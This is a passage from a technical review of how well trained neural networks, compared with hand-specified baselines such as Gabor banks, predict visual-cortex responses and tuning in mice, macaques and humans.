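### Mouse visual cortex

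Random weights do better in mice, where earlier work found that an untrained VGG-16 predicted neurons about as well as the trained version. Conwell and colleagues tested how general this was by comparing trained and untrained versions of 91 architectures. They used data from 6,619 neurons in six visual areas, recorded while mice saw 118 natural scenes 50 times each.

In 17 of the 91 architectures, including AlexNet and all the VGG networks, the untrained version predicted single neurons at least as well as the trained one. Training still improved the score by 0.81 standard deviations on average. Under RSA, the trained version scored higher in every architecture, by an average of 2.36 standard deviations.

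The two methods may disagree because a fitted readout can select the few random features that predict a neuron's responses, which RSA without fitted weights can't do. Conwell and colleagues also found that training made the largest difference in transformers and other networks without convolution. They concluded that the ties depend on properties of convolution, such as applying the same filter at every position, and not on random features in general. However, they used the same penalty strength for every model, which may account for some of the ties.

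A model that ties with VGG-16 on mouse data has only matched a poor model of the mouse. Mice have very blurred vision, and VGG-16 learned from sharp photographs. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system that self-learns an ecologically-general representation* measures scores against how well one animal's responses predict another's. VGG-16 reached 56% of that level, while the best models, shallow networks that learned from low-resolution images without labels, reached 90%. The results in mice therefore show that the usual training suits this species poorly, but they don't show how much more suitable training adds.

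An untrained control can also use a more realistic architecture. Shi, Tripp and colleagues (2022) based the architecture of *MouseNet* on measurements of the connections between mouse brain areas and the number of neurons in each. An untrained version of such a network tests how much the anatomy can explain, which an untrained VGG-16 can't do. *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* pairs an untrained VGG-16 with a fully connected network that has the same number of parameters but no convolution.

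### How the number of features affects the score

Adding features can raise a regression score even if none of them resembles what the neuron computes. Suppose a neuron responds to a weighted sum of 1,600 independent pixels, and the features are M random projections of those pixels. With unlimited noiseless data, the best readout explains M/1,600 of the neuron's variance on average. That is 6% with 100 projections, 50% with 800 and 100% with 1,600.

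Linear projections beyond the first 1,600 add no information, because the readout can already form any weighted sum of the pixels. Nonlinear features can keep adding information, which fits Kazemian and colleagues' finding that widening stopped helping once they removed the nonlinearity. With real data, a score can also fall as the number of features rises. When Leutenegger added the trained network's 32 features to the two for brightness and contrast, the score dropped from 0.081 to 0.068.

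The simplest remedy is to give every model the same number of features. Conwell and colleagues reduced each layer to 4,096 random projections, which is about enough to preserve the squared distances among 118 images to within 10%. In the macaque comparison, the same method would reduce VGG-19's 25,600 features to 5,544 before the readout is fitted.

Equal counts don't guarantee equal dimensionality, because many of the features may be nearly copies of one another. A common measure of effective dimensionality is

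d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance of the features along their i-th principal component. Ten components with equal variance give d = 10. If one of the ten holds 90% of the variance and the others share the rest, d is only 1.2. Two models with the same feature count can therefore give the readout very different amounts to work with. Keeping the same number of principal components from each is a stricter control, though it can discard a weak component that a neuron depends on.

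Scoring each model at several sizes, such as 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 features, and retuning the penalty each time is more informative. If the trained network leads at every size, the number of features doesn't explain its lead. If an untrained network catches up only at the largest sizes, training has made the representation more compact but no better once there are enough features. Matched random features provide a further check. Conwell and colleagues' 4,096 Fourier features scored close to zero, so feature count alone doesn't explain ResNet-50's score of 0.184.

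In *A Rotation-Equivariant Convolutional Neural Network Model of Primary Visual Cortex*, Ecker, Sinz and colleagues (2018) controlled for feature count in networks trained on 6,005 mouse V1 neurons. Ordinary networks with 32, 64 and 128 feature maps per layer had correlations of 0.39, 0.39 and 0.42. Doubling the last layer to 256 maps gave 0.41. A network that applies each learned filter at eight orientations reached 0.47 with 128 maps per layer, so its advantage came from the design, not the number of maps. Many of its learned features did not look like Gabor filters, which is some evidence that edge detectors alone do not account for mouse V1.

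### Combining controls and matching them to a claim

A network can beat GIST and Portilla–Simoncelli statistics when each is tested separately just because it contains both kinds of information. To rule this out, one can combine the controls into one feature set, fit a single readout, then add the network's features and measure how much the explained variance rises. The feature groups may need separate penalties, as in banded ridge regression. Leutenegger used one shared penalty, so the drop from 0.081 to 0.068 doesn't show that the network's features contained no additional information.

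Control models can also differ in how they were trained. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) compares a new training method with networks of the same architecture that learned from the same kind of data, and with hand-built models of V1 and V2. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) describes a family of vision transformers that differ systematically in architecture, training and type of image. Either design can test a claim about one kind of training, whereas a network with random weights can test only whether training matters.

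The smallest useful set of controls depends on the claim.

| Claim | Smallest set of controls | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Training helps | The same network with several sets of random weights | The trained network leads at the best layer of each, with and without a fitted readout |
| Training on object labels helps | The same network trained on the same images without labels | The network trained with labels leads |
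| Depth helps | A shallower network with the same training, receptive field size and number of features | The deeper network leads |
| Depth helps even without learning | A Gabor bank and wavelet scattering, with equal numbers of features | Scattering leads |
| Convolution helps | A fully connected network of the same size and training | The convolutional network leads |
| More than edges is needed | A Gabor bank with normalisation, combined with brightness and contrast maps; an equal number of network features | The network features lead, and they improve the prediction when added to the controls |
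| More than texture and layout is needed | Portilla–Simoncelli statistics and GIST in one readout | Adding the network features improves the prediction |
| The kind of features matters, not their number | The same number of random nonlinear features | The network leads at every feature count |

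## Reading a network's margin over the baseline in different brain areas

A network's margin over a Gabor bank is more informative in V1 than the same margin in a face-selective area of the ventral visual cortex. Beating the bank in V1 is evidence against the standard account of what the cells there compute. In the face area, it only confirms that the cells respond to more than edges, which few researchers doubted.

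A network's margin over the baseline means more in V1 because researchers know much more about that area, where simple patterns such as bars and gratings revealed what the cells respond to. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* explains why the same approach is harder in later areas. To learn what an area encodes, experimenters have to show the pattern its cells prefer, but they can't know which pattern that is until they have shown it. No hand-specified model of the ventral visual cortex is as well established as the Gabor model is in V1, so in the ventral visual cortex the Gabor bank is only a minimum for a network to beat.

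### What a win, a tie and a loss imply

| Network's score | In V1 | In ventral visual cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Well above the baseline | The network has something the baseline lacks, because of either a gap in the classical theory or a poor choice of filters, scale or readout | The network goes beyond local edges. Many different networks do, so the result barely favours any one of them |
| About level | The result gives no reason to abandon the classical account | Training and depth have added nothing that this test can detect |
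| Well below | The image scale, layer or readout is probably wrong, since most trained networks contain edge detectors | The same faults are likely, and the network fails even as a predictor |

A network that beats the baseline in V1 may be beating an incomplete version of the theory, so researchers should check the baseline before revising the theory. Cadena and colleagues' Gabor bank, for example, had no divisive normalisation, which may explain part of VGG-19's lead over it.

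Ties also need checking, because two models can earn the same score by predicting different parts of the responses. Suppose each model's predictions have a correlation of r with a voxel's responses, and the two sets of predictions have a correlation of c with each other. If both sets have the same variance, their average has a correlation with the responses of

r · √(2 / (1 + c))

With r = 0.45 and c = 0.95, averaging raises the correlation only to 0.46, so the models are nearly interchangeable. With c = 0.5, it rises to 0.52, so each model captures something the other misses.

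### V1-like models against inferior temporal cortex

Three papers from 2014 argued for deep networks as models of inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last area of the ventral pathway. *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) found that the better a network was at categorising objects, the better it predicted individual IT recordings.

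In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) tested a network from that work and two others against 168 recording sites in macaque IT. Their 1,960 images showed 49 computer-rendered objects from seven categories, at varying positions, sizes and angles on random backgrounds. A V1-like model stayed near chance at categorising the objects, however complex a decision rule the researchers allowed. They took this as evidence that the task was hard enough to be a useful test. On Caltech101, by contrast, a V1-like model had scored highly, which showed that the test was easy.

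The V1-like model was also highly dissimilar to IT under RSA, so beating it is weak evidence that a network resembles IT. Cadieu and colleagues used a more demanding reference, recordings from 128 sites in V4, an area that comes before IT in the pathway. A readout from V4 predicted the IT responses about as well as the networks did. The best network left more than 40% of the explainable variance unexplained.

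V4 and the networks tied overall, but they differed in which IT sites they predicted well. The scores of two of the networks had a correlation of 0.96 across IT sites, so they did well and badly at nearly the same sites. The correlation between V4's scores and those of the best network was only 0.48. Cadieu and colleagues suggest that V4 may have predicted some activity that it shares with IT for reasons unrelated to the image, which a model given only the image can't do.

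Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, used a wider range of simple models. They used RSA to compare 37 representations with IT in people and monkeys, on up to 96 images of isolated objects. The models included GIST, HMAX and a deep network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. HMAX and several computer-vision models did well in early visual cortex. Most also had a small but statistically significant correlation with IT. So in ventral areas, a score significantly above zero is a very weak result, and a network has to score significantly above the baseline.

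None of the models with little or no training on labels reached the noise limit in IT or reproduced its strong division between animate and inanimate objects. The deep network's last layers came close to the limit, and Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte reached it by reweighting the network's features to emphasise categories. They suggested that intensive training on labels might be necessary. But the deep network differed from the other models in labels, depth and amount of training, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered.

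A control can also be strong in one area and weak in another. Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics*, scanned 15 people as they viewed 118 photographs. Under RSA, an untrained network matched V1 better than the same network trained on objects did, but it matched IT and part of the parietal cortex worse. They combined the features of all layers for this comparison, so the trained network's late layers may have lowered its score in V1.

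Whatever the size of a network's margin, comparing which layer best predicts each brain area helps show whether its layers follow the order of the areas. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* found that most trained networks predicted V4 best from a later layer than the one that best predicted V1. In an untrained network and in one trained to find edges, the same layer was best for both areas. A network can therefore beat a Gabor bank in V4 without its layers following that order.

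### Seven classical baselines, a written program and AlexNet

The 2014 papers left open how much of a network's lead in ventral areas a better hand-specified model could match. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta and colleagues address this by having an AI agent write image features as computer code and revise them over 600 iterations, using brain-prediction scores as feedback. The agent could not use training, so it had to set every filter and weight by formula or from a fixed random seed. The final program has 865 lines and produces 9,996 features.

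Mehta and colleagues compared the program found by their search with AlexNet and seven classical baselines: Gabor banks with and without normalisation, GIST, HMAX, wavelet scattering, Portilla–Simoncelli statistics and a model of contour curvature. The search used LAION-fMRI, which contains scans of five people viewing 25,052 natural images. They then froze the program and fitted only its readout for four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. In a separate run, they searched using data from three of the LAION-fMRI participants and tested the resulting program on the other two, using 747 images held out from the search.

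| Test data | Areas | Best single baseline | Program | Program's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Scenes Dataset | Early | 0.400 | 0.443 | 0.043 (11%) |
| Natural Scenes Dataset | Ventral | 0.256 | 0.317 | 0.061 (24%) |
| LAION-fMRI, two held-out people | Early | 0.472 | 0.518 | 0.046 (10%) |
| LAION-fMRI, two held-out people | Ventral | 0.309 | 0.409 | 0.100 (32%) |

The scores are average correlations between predicted and measured responses. Noise in a voxel lowers every model's expected correlation by the same factor, so the percentage lead is better than the difference in correlation for comparing areas with different noise levels. By either measure, the program leads the classical models by more in ventral areas than in early ones. Both LAION-fMRI rows use the normalised Gabor bank as the baseline.

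AlexNet shows the same pattern more strongly. In the early areas of the Natural Scenes Dataset, it scored about the same as the program, so it led the best baseline by roughly 11%. In ventral areas it scored 0.391, 53% above the best baseline. This fits the view that normalised filter responses describe early visual cortex fairly well but describe the areas beyond it poorly.

How large AlexNet's lead looks in ventral areas depends on the baseline.

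| Baseline, ventral areas of the Natural Scenes Dataset | Score | AlexNet's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Best single classical model | 0.256 | 0.135 |
| All seven classical models in one readout | 0.283 | 0.108 |
| The program | 0.317 | 0.074 |

The program closes 45% of the 0.135 gap with no trained weights, so a researcher who saw only the first row might wrongly credit the whole gap to features that AlexNet learned from photographs. The two models also gain from some of the same information. In LAION-fMRI, the predictions of AlexNet's second convolutional layer correlated at 0.81 with the program's. After Mehta and colleagues removed from both sets of predictions what the normalised Gabor bank could predict, the correlation was 0.50.

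The normalised Gabor bank scores 0.309 in ventral areas, far above zero, even though its filters detect only local edges. Edges can correlate with categories in photographs. For the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes, Mehta and colleagues' program predicts the highest responses to photographs of buildings and other scenes full of straight lines. The image they generated to maximise the prediction was a lattice of horizontal and vertical lines. A filter bank can detect those lines, and so predict part of the area's response, without representing buildings.

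### How fair the comparison is

An agent revised the program over 600 iterations, while the baselines had no comparable search. The program began as a random projection of the pixels and scored an average of 0.148 across early and ventral areas. Most of the improvement came in the first nine iterations, when the agent rebuilt the classical V1 stage of Gabor filters and normalisation and added colour channels. The score reached 0.467 at iteration 87 and 0.488 at iteration 600, compared with 0.430 for the normalised Gabor baseline.

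The final program compresses responses logarithmically and summarises them over a grid that is finer near the centre of gaze. These later refinements are consistent with the classical theory, and a V1 model could also include them, so part of the program's 10% or 11% lead in early areas may reflect better tuning. One could test this by giving the same agent another 600 iterations while restricting it to Gabor filters and normalisation.

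Overfitting to the search images is a less likely explanation. In the three-person run, the program scored 0.536 both on images that had guided the search and on images that had not. Testing on new people and a second dataset also guards against overfitting, but neither test makes up for the unequal effort spent on the baselines.

The program was not a fixed baseline for LAION-fMRI, because the search used brain scores from that dataset. It is much closer to a fixed baseline for the Natural Scenes Dataset, whose responses did not influence the program's features.

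The combined baseline may be weaker than necessary. It puts 18,386 features into one readout, with a single penalty for each voxel. Mehta and colleagues rescaled the seven sets of features to give them equal weight, and the combined model scored lower in ventral areas without this step. A separate penalty for each set might have raised its score further, which would have reduced the program's lead of 0.034.

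AlexNet dates from 2012 and is the only trained network in the comparison. Schrimpf and colleagues' results suggest that a more accurate network would have a larger lead in ventral areas. If such a network scored 0.45 on the same voxels, the program would close 31% of the gap instead of 45%. There is less reason to expect a large change in early areas, where AlexNet only matched a hand-written model.

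### When very different networks tie

In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 newer networks with fMRI responses from ten people watching three-second videos. The highest overall scores came from V-JEPA 2, a family of networks that learn from unlabelled video by predicting missing parts. CLIP, which learns to match images with text, and VGGT, which reconstructs three-dimensional scenes, scored nearly as high. These networks differ in architecture, training data and task.

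Höfling and colleagues call a network effectively equivalent to the best network if its average score falls within the 95% confidence interval of the best network's average, which they computed by resampling the ten participants. For most brain areas, several networks met this criterion, so ranking them by score would suggest distinctions that the data don't clearly support.

With a fitted linear readout, the best networks predicted a person's responses at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every area. One person's scans are noisy, so this is an easier standard to meet than the average of the other nine people, which gives a substantially better prediction. RSA scores were further from the limit. In V1, the top V-JEPA 2 network reached 57% of the average similarity between two people's brains.

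The V1 scores also show why a fixed baseline would help. Under RSA, a network trained to mark edges in indoor scenes reached 34% of the similarity between two brains, while a ResNet-50 trained to recognise objects reached 33%. Across the whole visual cortex, the edge detector's family of networks scored consistently lower than the others. Höfling and colleagues did not include a Gabor bank. If one had also reached about 34% in V1, it would have been hard to attribute ResNet-50's score there to its training in object recognition.

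Training with labels made little difference in V4, where a ResNet-50 reached 44% without labels and 42% with them. This is some evidence against Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte's suggestion that networks must be trained on labels to match ventral areas, although V4 comes before IT.

To separate tied networks, Höfling and colleagues compared how well each one matches all the other areas. They used responses in one person's V1 to predict responses in 19 visual areas of another person, which gives a list of 19 scores. Each area had a distinctive list, which was similar across pairs of people. A network layer that resembles V1 should produce a list similar to V1's.

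Many of the tied networks failed this test. The V-JEPA 2 networks scored highly for individual areas, but their lists matched the brain's poorly for most areas. With a linear readout, they predicted V1 and higher areas about equally well, which a good model of V1 should not do. For most areas, far fewer candidates remained when a network had to be equivalent to the best one on both measures. Even the best lists matched the brain's less closely than people's lists matched each other.

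### Deciding whether a small margin matters

A small margin can still be consistent across people. Suppose a network's scores have a standard deviation of 0.06 across ten people, so the 95% confidence interval for its average extends about 0.037 in each direction. A second network that scores 0.02 lower in every person falls inside that interval and counts as effectively equivalent, despite the consistent difference. It is better to compute the margin for each person and then look at how much the margins vary. In Mehta and colleagues' comparison, the program's lead over the best baseline ranged from 0.035 to 0.054 in early areas across the four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, and from 0.057 to 0.064 in ventral areas.

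All four people were tested on the same 998 images, so the consistency could partly reflect the choice of images. Resampling the images as well as the people would show how much it does. The margin should also hold under reasonable changes to the procedure, such as the change of readout that eliminated VGG-19's lead over the Gabor bank.

A small but reliable margin over a well-tuned, normalised Gabor bank in V1 means that the classical model already captures nearly all of the response variation that the network predicts for those images. The remainder may come from a mechanism the classical model lacks, and the next step is to find out which neurons and images produce it. In ventral areas, the same small margin is a poor result for the network, because it barely improves on a model that nobody proposes as an account of those areas.

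Before drawing conclusions from a small margin, a researcher should check that the images could have revealed a larger one. If every building has straight lines and every face is a round patch in the centre of the picture, edges and categories predict much the same responses. Images like those of Cadieu and colleagues, which vary each object's position, size, angle and background, weaken the link between edges and categories.

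Höfling and colleagues' list of scores suggests another use for the baseline. A Gabor bank should predict V1 well and later areas progressively worse, relative to how well one person's brain predicts another's. If a network layer ties with the bank in V1 but predicts the face and scene areas much better than the bank does, the layer contains information that a V1 model lacks. The tie is then evidence that the layer can predict V1, but much weaker evidence that it works like V1.

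## Comparing tuning properties and perceptual sensitivity

A network layer can predict V1 responses as well as a Gabor bank does even if none of its units behaves like a V1 neuron. Researchers can check individual units by repeating classical physiology experiments on them. They can also test whether people notice the small image changes that affect the model most. Hand-specified models of early vision have done better than trained networks on both kinds of test, although some of the physiology tests reuse data that were also used to build the winning model.

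### How equal scores can hide different units

A readout's score depends on what a weighted sum of features can predict, not on what each feature does. Suppose one model has a unit z₁ that responds to vertical gratings and a unit z₂ that responds to horizontal ones. A second model has the units

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

The unit u₁ responds equally to vertical and horizontal gratings, so it doesn't resemble an orientation-tuned cell. But (u₁ + u₂)/√2 equals z₁, so a linear readout can use either pair equally well. Ridge regression makes identical predictions from both because this rotation of the features doesn't change the sum of squared weights. The rotation also preserves the distances and dot products between images, so CKA and RSA with Euclidean distances can't distinguish the two models, though measuring the units one at a time can.

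The choice of images can also hide differences between models. If every photograph covers only the central degree of the visual field, two models that differ only in their response to the surround get the same score. Natural photographs also rarely isolate the effect of a mask. Burg and colleagues' models with and without normalisation differed far more clearly in a simulated mask experiment than in FEV.

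### Running physiology experiments on a model

Marques, Schrimpf and DiCarlo (2021), in *Multi-scale hierarchical neural network models*, used no readout in their main test. They treated each unit in a network layer as one V1 neuron and compared the population of units with published macaque data. A unit's tuning in degrees depends on its layer and on how much of the visual field the image spans, so they tried several layers of 13 networks with images spanning 4 to 10 degrees. This gave 736 candidate models of V1.

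For each candidate, they first located the units' receptive fields with small gratings and kept the units centred on the test position. They presented these units with gratings that varied in orientation, spatial frequency and size, along with textures and matching noise images. They then linearly rescaled the outputs into firing rates so that the median response to a blank grey image was 0.82 spikes a second and the median of the units' strongest grating responses was 33.8, as in macaques.

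From these responses they computed 22 properties. One is circular variance, which measures how broadly a unit is tuned to orientation:

CV = 1 − |Σ r(θ)e²ⁱᶿ| / Σ r(θ)

Here r(θ) is the response to a grating of orientation θ, and the exponent doubles the angle because a grating looks the same after half a turn. CV is 0 for a unit that responds to only one orientation and 1 for a unit that responds equally to all of them. The surround suppression index is the fraction of its peak response that a unit loses as a grating grows past its receptive field. A unit that fires 40 spikes a second at the best size and 28 for a very large grating has an index of 0.3.

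For each property, Marques and colleagues drew as many units from the model as there were neurons in the original experiment. They compared the two distributions using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 50% of the neurons but 80% of the units have a suppression index below 0.2, the distance is at least 0.3. They divided each distance by the largest value possible for that macaque distribution, then computed

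similarity = (1 − K_model) / (1 − K_brain)

K_model is the rescaled distance between the model and the macaque data, and K_brain is the distance between repeats of the macaque experiment, estimated by resampling its data. With K_model at 0.28 and K_brain at 0.10, the similarity score is (1 − 0.28)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.80. A score of 1 means the model differs from the data no more than a second experiment would. Marques and colleagues repeated the sampling 1,000 times, averaged the scores within seven groups of properties, and averaged the groups into a composite.

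For every property, at least one candidate scored above 0.9, but no candidate matched all 22. One reason is that different layers scored best on different properties. Candidates with realistic preferred grating sizes tended to have unrealistic responses to texture, with a correlation of −0.59 between the two scores. Preferred orientation was the easiest property to match, with a median score of 0.96, and the diameter of the suppressive surround was the hardest, at 0.41.

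The comparison also included two hand-specified models. One sampled Gabor parameters from macaque data as the VOneBlock does, but omitted its random noise and added divisive normalisation. The other was Cadena and colleagues' Gabor bank. The last column averages several conventional measures, including explained variance, RSA and CKA, on 102 macaque V1 neurons.

| Model | Composite tuning score | Average conventional score |
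|---|---|---|
| Sampled Gabor filters with normalisation | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Best network layer on each measure | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Cadena and colleagues' Gabor bank | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The network that scored 0.43 was trained adversarially, on images that each carried a small change designed to cause an error. The best network without adversarial or other special training scored 0.36. Many networks beat Cadena and colleagues' bank, as VGG-19 had in the original comparison. Marques and colleagues therefore attribute the hand-specified model's better result here mainly to its parameters, not to the different neurons.

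Across the 736 candidates, the tuning composite correlated at 0.61 with explained variance, but some of the tuning data came from the same neurons used to compute the explained-variance scores. When Marques and colleagues averaged the properties directly and left out the seven that overlapped, the correlation was 0.42. The two kinds of score clearly share information, but neither can replace the other.

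Marques and colleagues also compared tuning scores with behaviour. They chose the most V1-like layer for each of 52 combinations of network and image size. That layer's tuning score correlated at 0.79 with how closely the full network's image-by-image recognition errors matched people's. The 52 combinations came from only 13 networks, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 52 separate networks. The correlation also can't show that better V1 tuning caused the closer match.

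### VOneNet and a network with added V1 components

Brain-Score's overall V1 score is the average of two tests, one for predicting the responses of the 102 neurons and one for the tuning composite. VOneNet is an object-recognition network with the VOneBlock as its first stage. The VOneBlock's filters are fixed, so its V1 scores don't depend on the rest of the network. Dapello and colleagues found that the VOneBlock explained 0.375 of the variance in the 102 neurons' responses. The tuning score of 0.90 belongs to the later version with normalisation, not to the original VOneBlock.

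Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler (2023), in *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture*, took a different approach. They put V1-like components inside a ResNet-50 and let it learn its filters by classifying photographs 64 pixels wide. They always used the same layer as V1, whereas most entrants to Brain-Score choose the layer for themselves. The four components were:

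- centre-surround filters, which subtract a broad blur from a narrow one;
- local receptive fields, which allow a filter to differ from one position to the next;
- tuned normalisation, which divides each unit's response mainly by the activity of units for a different feature at the same position;
- cortical magnification, which gives the centre of the image more of the feature map than the edges.

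| Version of ResNet-50 | Prediction | Tuning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.295 | 0.805 | 0.550 |
| Centre-surround filters only | 0.304 | 0.786 | 0.545 |
| Local receptive fields only | 0.300 | 0.799 | 0.550 |
| Tuned normalisation only | 0.274 | 0.820 | 0.547 |
| Cortical magnification only | 0.370 | 0.805 | 0.587 |
| All four | 0.357 | 0.852 | 0.605 |
| All but centre-surround filters | 0.353 | 0.857 | 0.605 |
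| All but local receptive fields | 0.340 | 0.858 | 0.599 |
| All but tuned normalisation | 0.364 | 0.820 | 0.592 |
| All but cortical magnification | 0.276 | 0.834 | 0.555 |
| All four, with adversarial training | 0.430 | 0.829 | 0.629 |

Tuned normalisation alone barely changed the overall score because it raised the tuning score but lowered the prediction score. The full network showed the same trade-off. Removing tuned normalisation lowered the tuning score by 0.032 and raised the prediction score by 0.007, so a researcher who selected components by prediction alone would have left it out.

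Cortical magnification produced most of the gain in prediction but made surround suppression less realistic. Adding it alone lowered the surround score from 0.820 to 0.664, and removing it from the full network raised the score from 0.779 to 0.890. Adding centre-surround filters alone also lowered the score, to 0.773.

Some of the differences are too small to interpret. The scores for single components are averages over three training runs, and the overall score for cortical magnification had a standard deviation of 0.014 across runs. Pogoncheff and colleagues don't report a standard deviation for the combinations, so the loss of 0.006 from removing local receptive fields could easily be chance.

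The full network with adversarial training scored highest on all three V1 measures. The previous best scores were 0.409 for prediction, 0.816 for tuning and 0.594 overall, each from a different model. But the adversarially trained network's accuracy on ImageNet was 45%, compared with 61% for the unmodified network. A higher V1 score didn't guarantee robustness either. The version with all four components and ordinary training classified 23% of corrupted photographs correctly, compared with 28% for the unmodified network.

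Pogoncheff and colleagues say their best networks accurately approximate all the V1 tuning properties in the test. That is generous, since the version with all four components scored only 0.756 for response selectivity, and its composite score of 0.852 is below the sampled Gabor model's 0.90.

Those rankings date from 2023 and don't establish which model leads now, since work on V1-like front ends has continued. In *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) put a model of the stages before cortex in front of the VOneBlock and chose the added model's parameters to match recordings from those stages. V1 data therefore test the added model more independently than they test the VOneBlock. Prediction scores may not be enough to choose between such models, because Höfling and colleagues found many different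 networks to be effectively equivalent.

### When the test contains the model's own data

The sampled Gabor model scores 0.09 higher than the best network layer, but this is not a clear win for the classical account of V1 because the test includes some of the distributions that supplied the model's parameters. Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, list the sources of the VOneBlock's parameters as two 1982 papers by De Valois and colleagues, a 1976 paper by Schiller and colleagues and a 2002 paper by Ringach on the shape of receptive fields. The tuning test also uses the De Valois and Schiller data.

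| Property in the test | Original VOneBlock | Version with normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred orientation, peak spatial frequency | Sampled from data in the test | Sampled from data in the test |
| Width of orientation and frequency tuning, receptive field size | Follows largely from sampled filter shapes | Follows largely from sampled filter shapes |
| Surround suppression | Independent test | Strength based on data in the test |
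| Texture modulation | Independent test | Independent test |
| Strongest response to gratings | Median matched for every model | Median matched for every model |

The second row is a weaker form of circularity, because a Gabor filter's shape determines how sharply it is tuned. For a round filter whose envelope has a standard deviation of n stripe cycles, the response falls to half its maximum when the grating turns by an angle Δ, where

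sin(Δ/2) = 0.094/n

The angle is about 22 degrees when n = 0.5 and about 11 degrees when n = 1. Using realistic filter shapes therefore makes the tuning widths much more realistic, even if nobody samples the widths directly.

Surround suppression is a real test of the original VOneBlock, which has no normalisation, but not of the later version. For that version, Marques and colleagues drew each channel's normalisation strength from a published distribution of suppression indices, which the tuning test also includes. They then generated 80 versions of the model with different values for three general settings, scored them on the test, and reported the best. The network result was the best of 736 candidates, so both results benefited from selection, but only the Gabor model had the macaque distributions built in.

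Texture modulation does not have this problem, but it is an easy test for a filter bank. A bank that measures the energy at each orientation and frequency should respond about equally to a texture and its matching noise, as V1 neurons do, without any mechanism for texture. The test is harder for networks, because units in their deeper layers respond more strongly to texture than to noise.

Scoring a model on properties that were used to set its parameters doesn't always give it an advantage. Most networks already match the distribution of preferred orientations, so a model gains little by sampling from it. But orientation tuning, spatial frequency tuning, receptive field size and surround suppression make up four of the seven groups in the composite, so a lead of 0.16 in each would produce the whole lead of 0.09, even if the model and the network tied on the other three. A fairer comparison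 would report the groups separately and recompute the composite from the independent properties. Better still, one could sample the parameters from one laboratory's neurons and test the model on another's.

The test also compares one property at a time, so a model can match every distribution and still combine the properties wrongly. Barbulescu and colleagues built two VOneBlocks whose combinations of properties differed widely, one with parameters sampled from macaque data and the other with parameters drawn uniformly and independently from the same ranges. The macaque-based version had hardly any filters with a high spatial frequency and a very small envelope, while the uniform version had many, and these filters responded more strongly than any other group.

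A uniform bank would be a good control for the tuning test, but Barbulescu and colleagues used theirs to study how well networks classify corrupted photographs. The macaque-based front end improved accuracy by about 8% relative to an ordinary ResNet-18, averaged over corruption types. The uniform front end did about 9% worse than the macaque-based one, which cancels the improvement. This is independent evidence that the sampled parameters are useful, though it doesn't show that the model's units are tuned like V1 neurons.

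### The distortions people see most and least easily

Perceptual tests avoid this kind of overlap by collecting new judgements from people. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, used each model to design the images for its own test. Suppose a model turns an image x into responses f(x), and someone adds a faint pattern e to the image. The squared change in the responses is approximately

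eᵀJe, with J = (∂f/∂x)ᵀ(∂f/∂x)

where ∂f/∂x contains the derivative of every response with respect to every pixel. If every response carries the same amount of random noise, J is the model's Fisher information matrix, which describes how well an ideal observer could detect each small change. Its eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the pattern that the model predicts people will see most easily, and the one with the smallest eigenvalue is the pattern it predicts they will find hardest to see. The predicted detection threshold is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the eigenvalue. If one eigenvalue is 100 times the other, people should need only a tenth as much of the first pattern.

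Berardino and colleagues computed both patterns for six photographs. On each trial, a person saw the original and a distorted version for one second each and chose the more distorted one. The threshold was the amount of distortion at which the person chose correctly 75% of the time, estimated from 120 trials per pattern. A model's score is

D = average of ln(T_least / T_most)

where T_least and T_most are people's thresholds for the two patterns, and the average runs over people and photographs. If people need 20 times as much of the supposedly hard pattern, D is 3.0. If they see both patterns equally well, D is 0.

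Ten people took part in the tests of VGG-16. Its early layers predicted human sensitivity better than its deeper ones. The patterns that the deeper layers predicted would be nearly invisible were often easy for people to see.

Nineteen people took part in tests of six other models, which were all fitted to an existing collection of human ratings of distorted photographs. Four were models of the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), which relays signals from the eyes to V1. The simplest applies a centre-surround filter and a smooth threshold. The other three add gain control. They divide the filter's output by a local measure of brightness, and two of them then divide the result by a local measure of contrast. The full model has separate channels for light and dark spots and only 12 parameters. The other two models were a four-layer convolutional network with 436,908 parameters and a weighted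 combination of VGG-16's convolutional layers.

| Model | Correlation with held-out ratings | Result with its own distortions |
|---|---|---|
| LGN, no gain control | 0.66 | Least accurate of the LGN models |
| LGN, brightness gain control | 0.74 | Better than every VGG-16 layer |
| LGN, brightness and contrast gain control | 0.83 | Better than every VGG-16 layer |
| Full LGN model | 0.82 | Better than every VGG-16 layer |
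| Weighted VGG-16 | 0.84 | Somewhat worse than early VGG-16 layers |
| Four-layer network | 0.86 | Somewhat worse than early VGG-16 layers |

The four-layer network best predicted ratings of ordinary distortions. The LGN model with only brightness gain control was much worse at this but beat the network on the synthesised distortions. The network's errors appeared in a test aimed at its own extreme predictions but not in a held-out test with familiar kinds of distortion.

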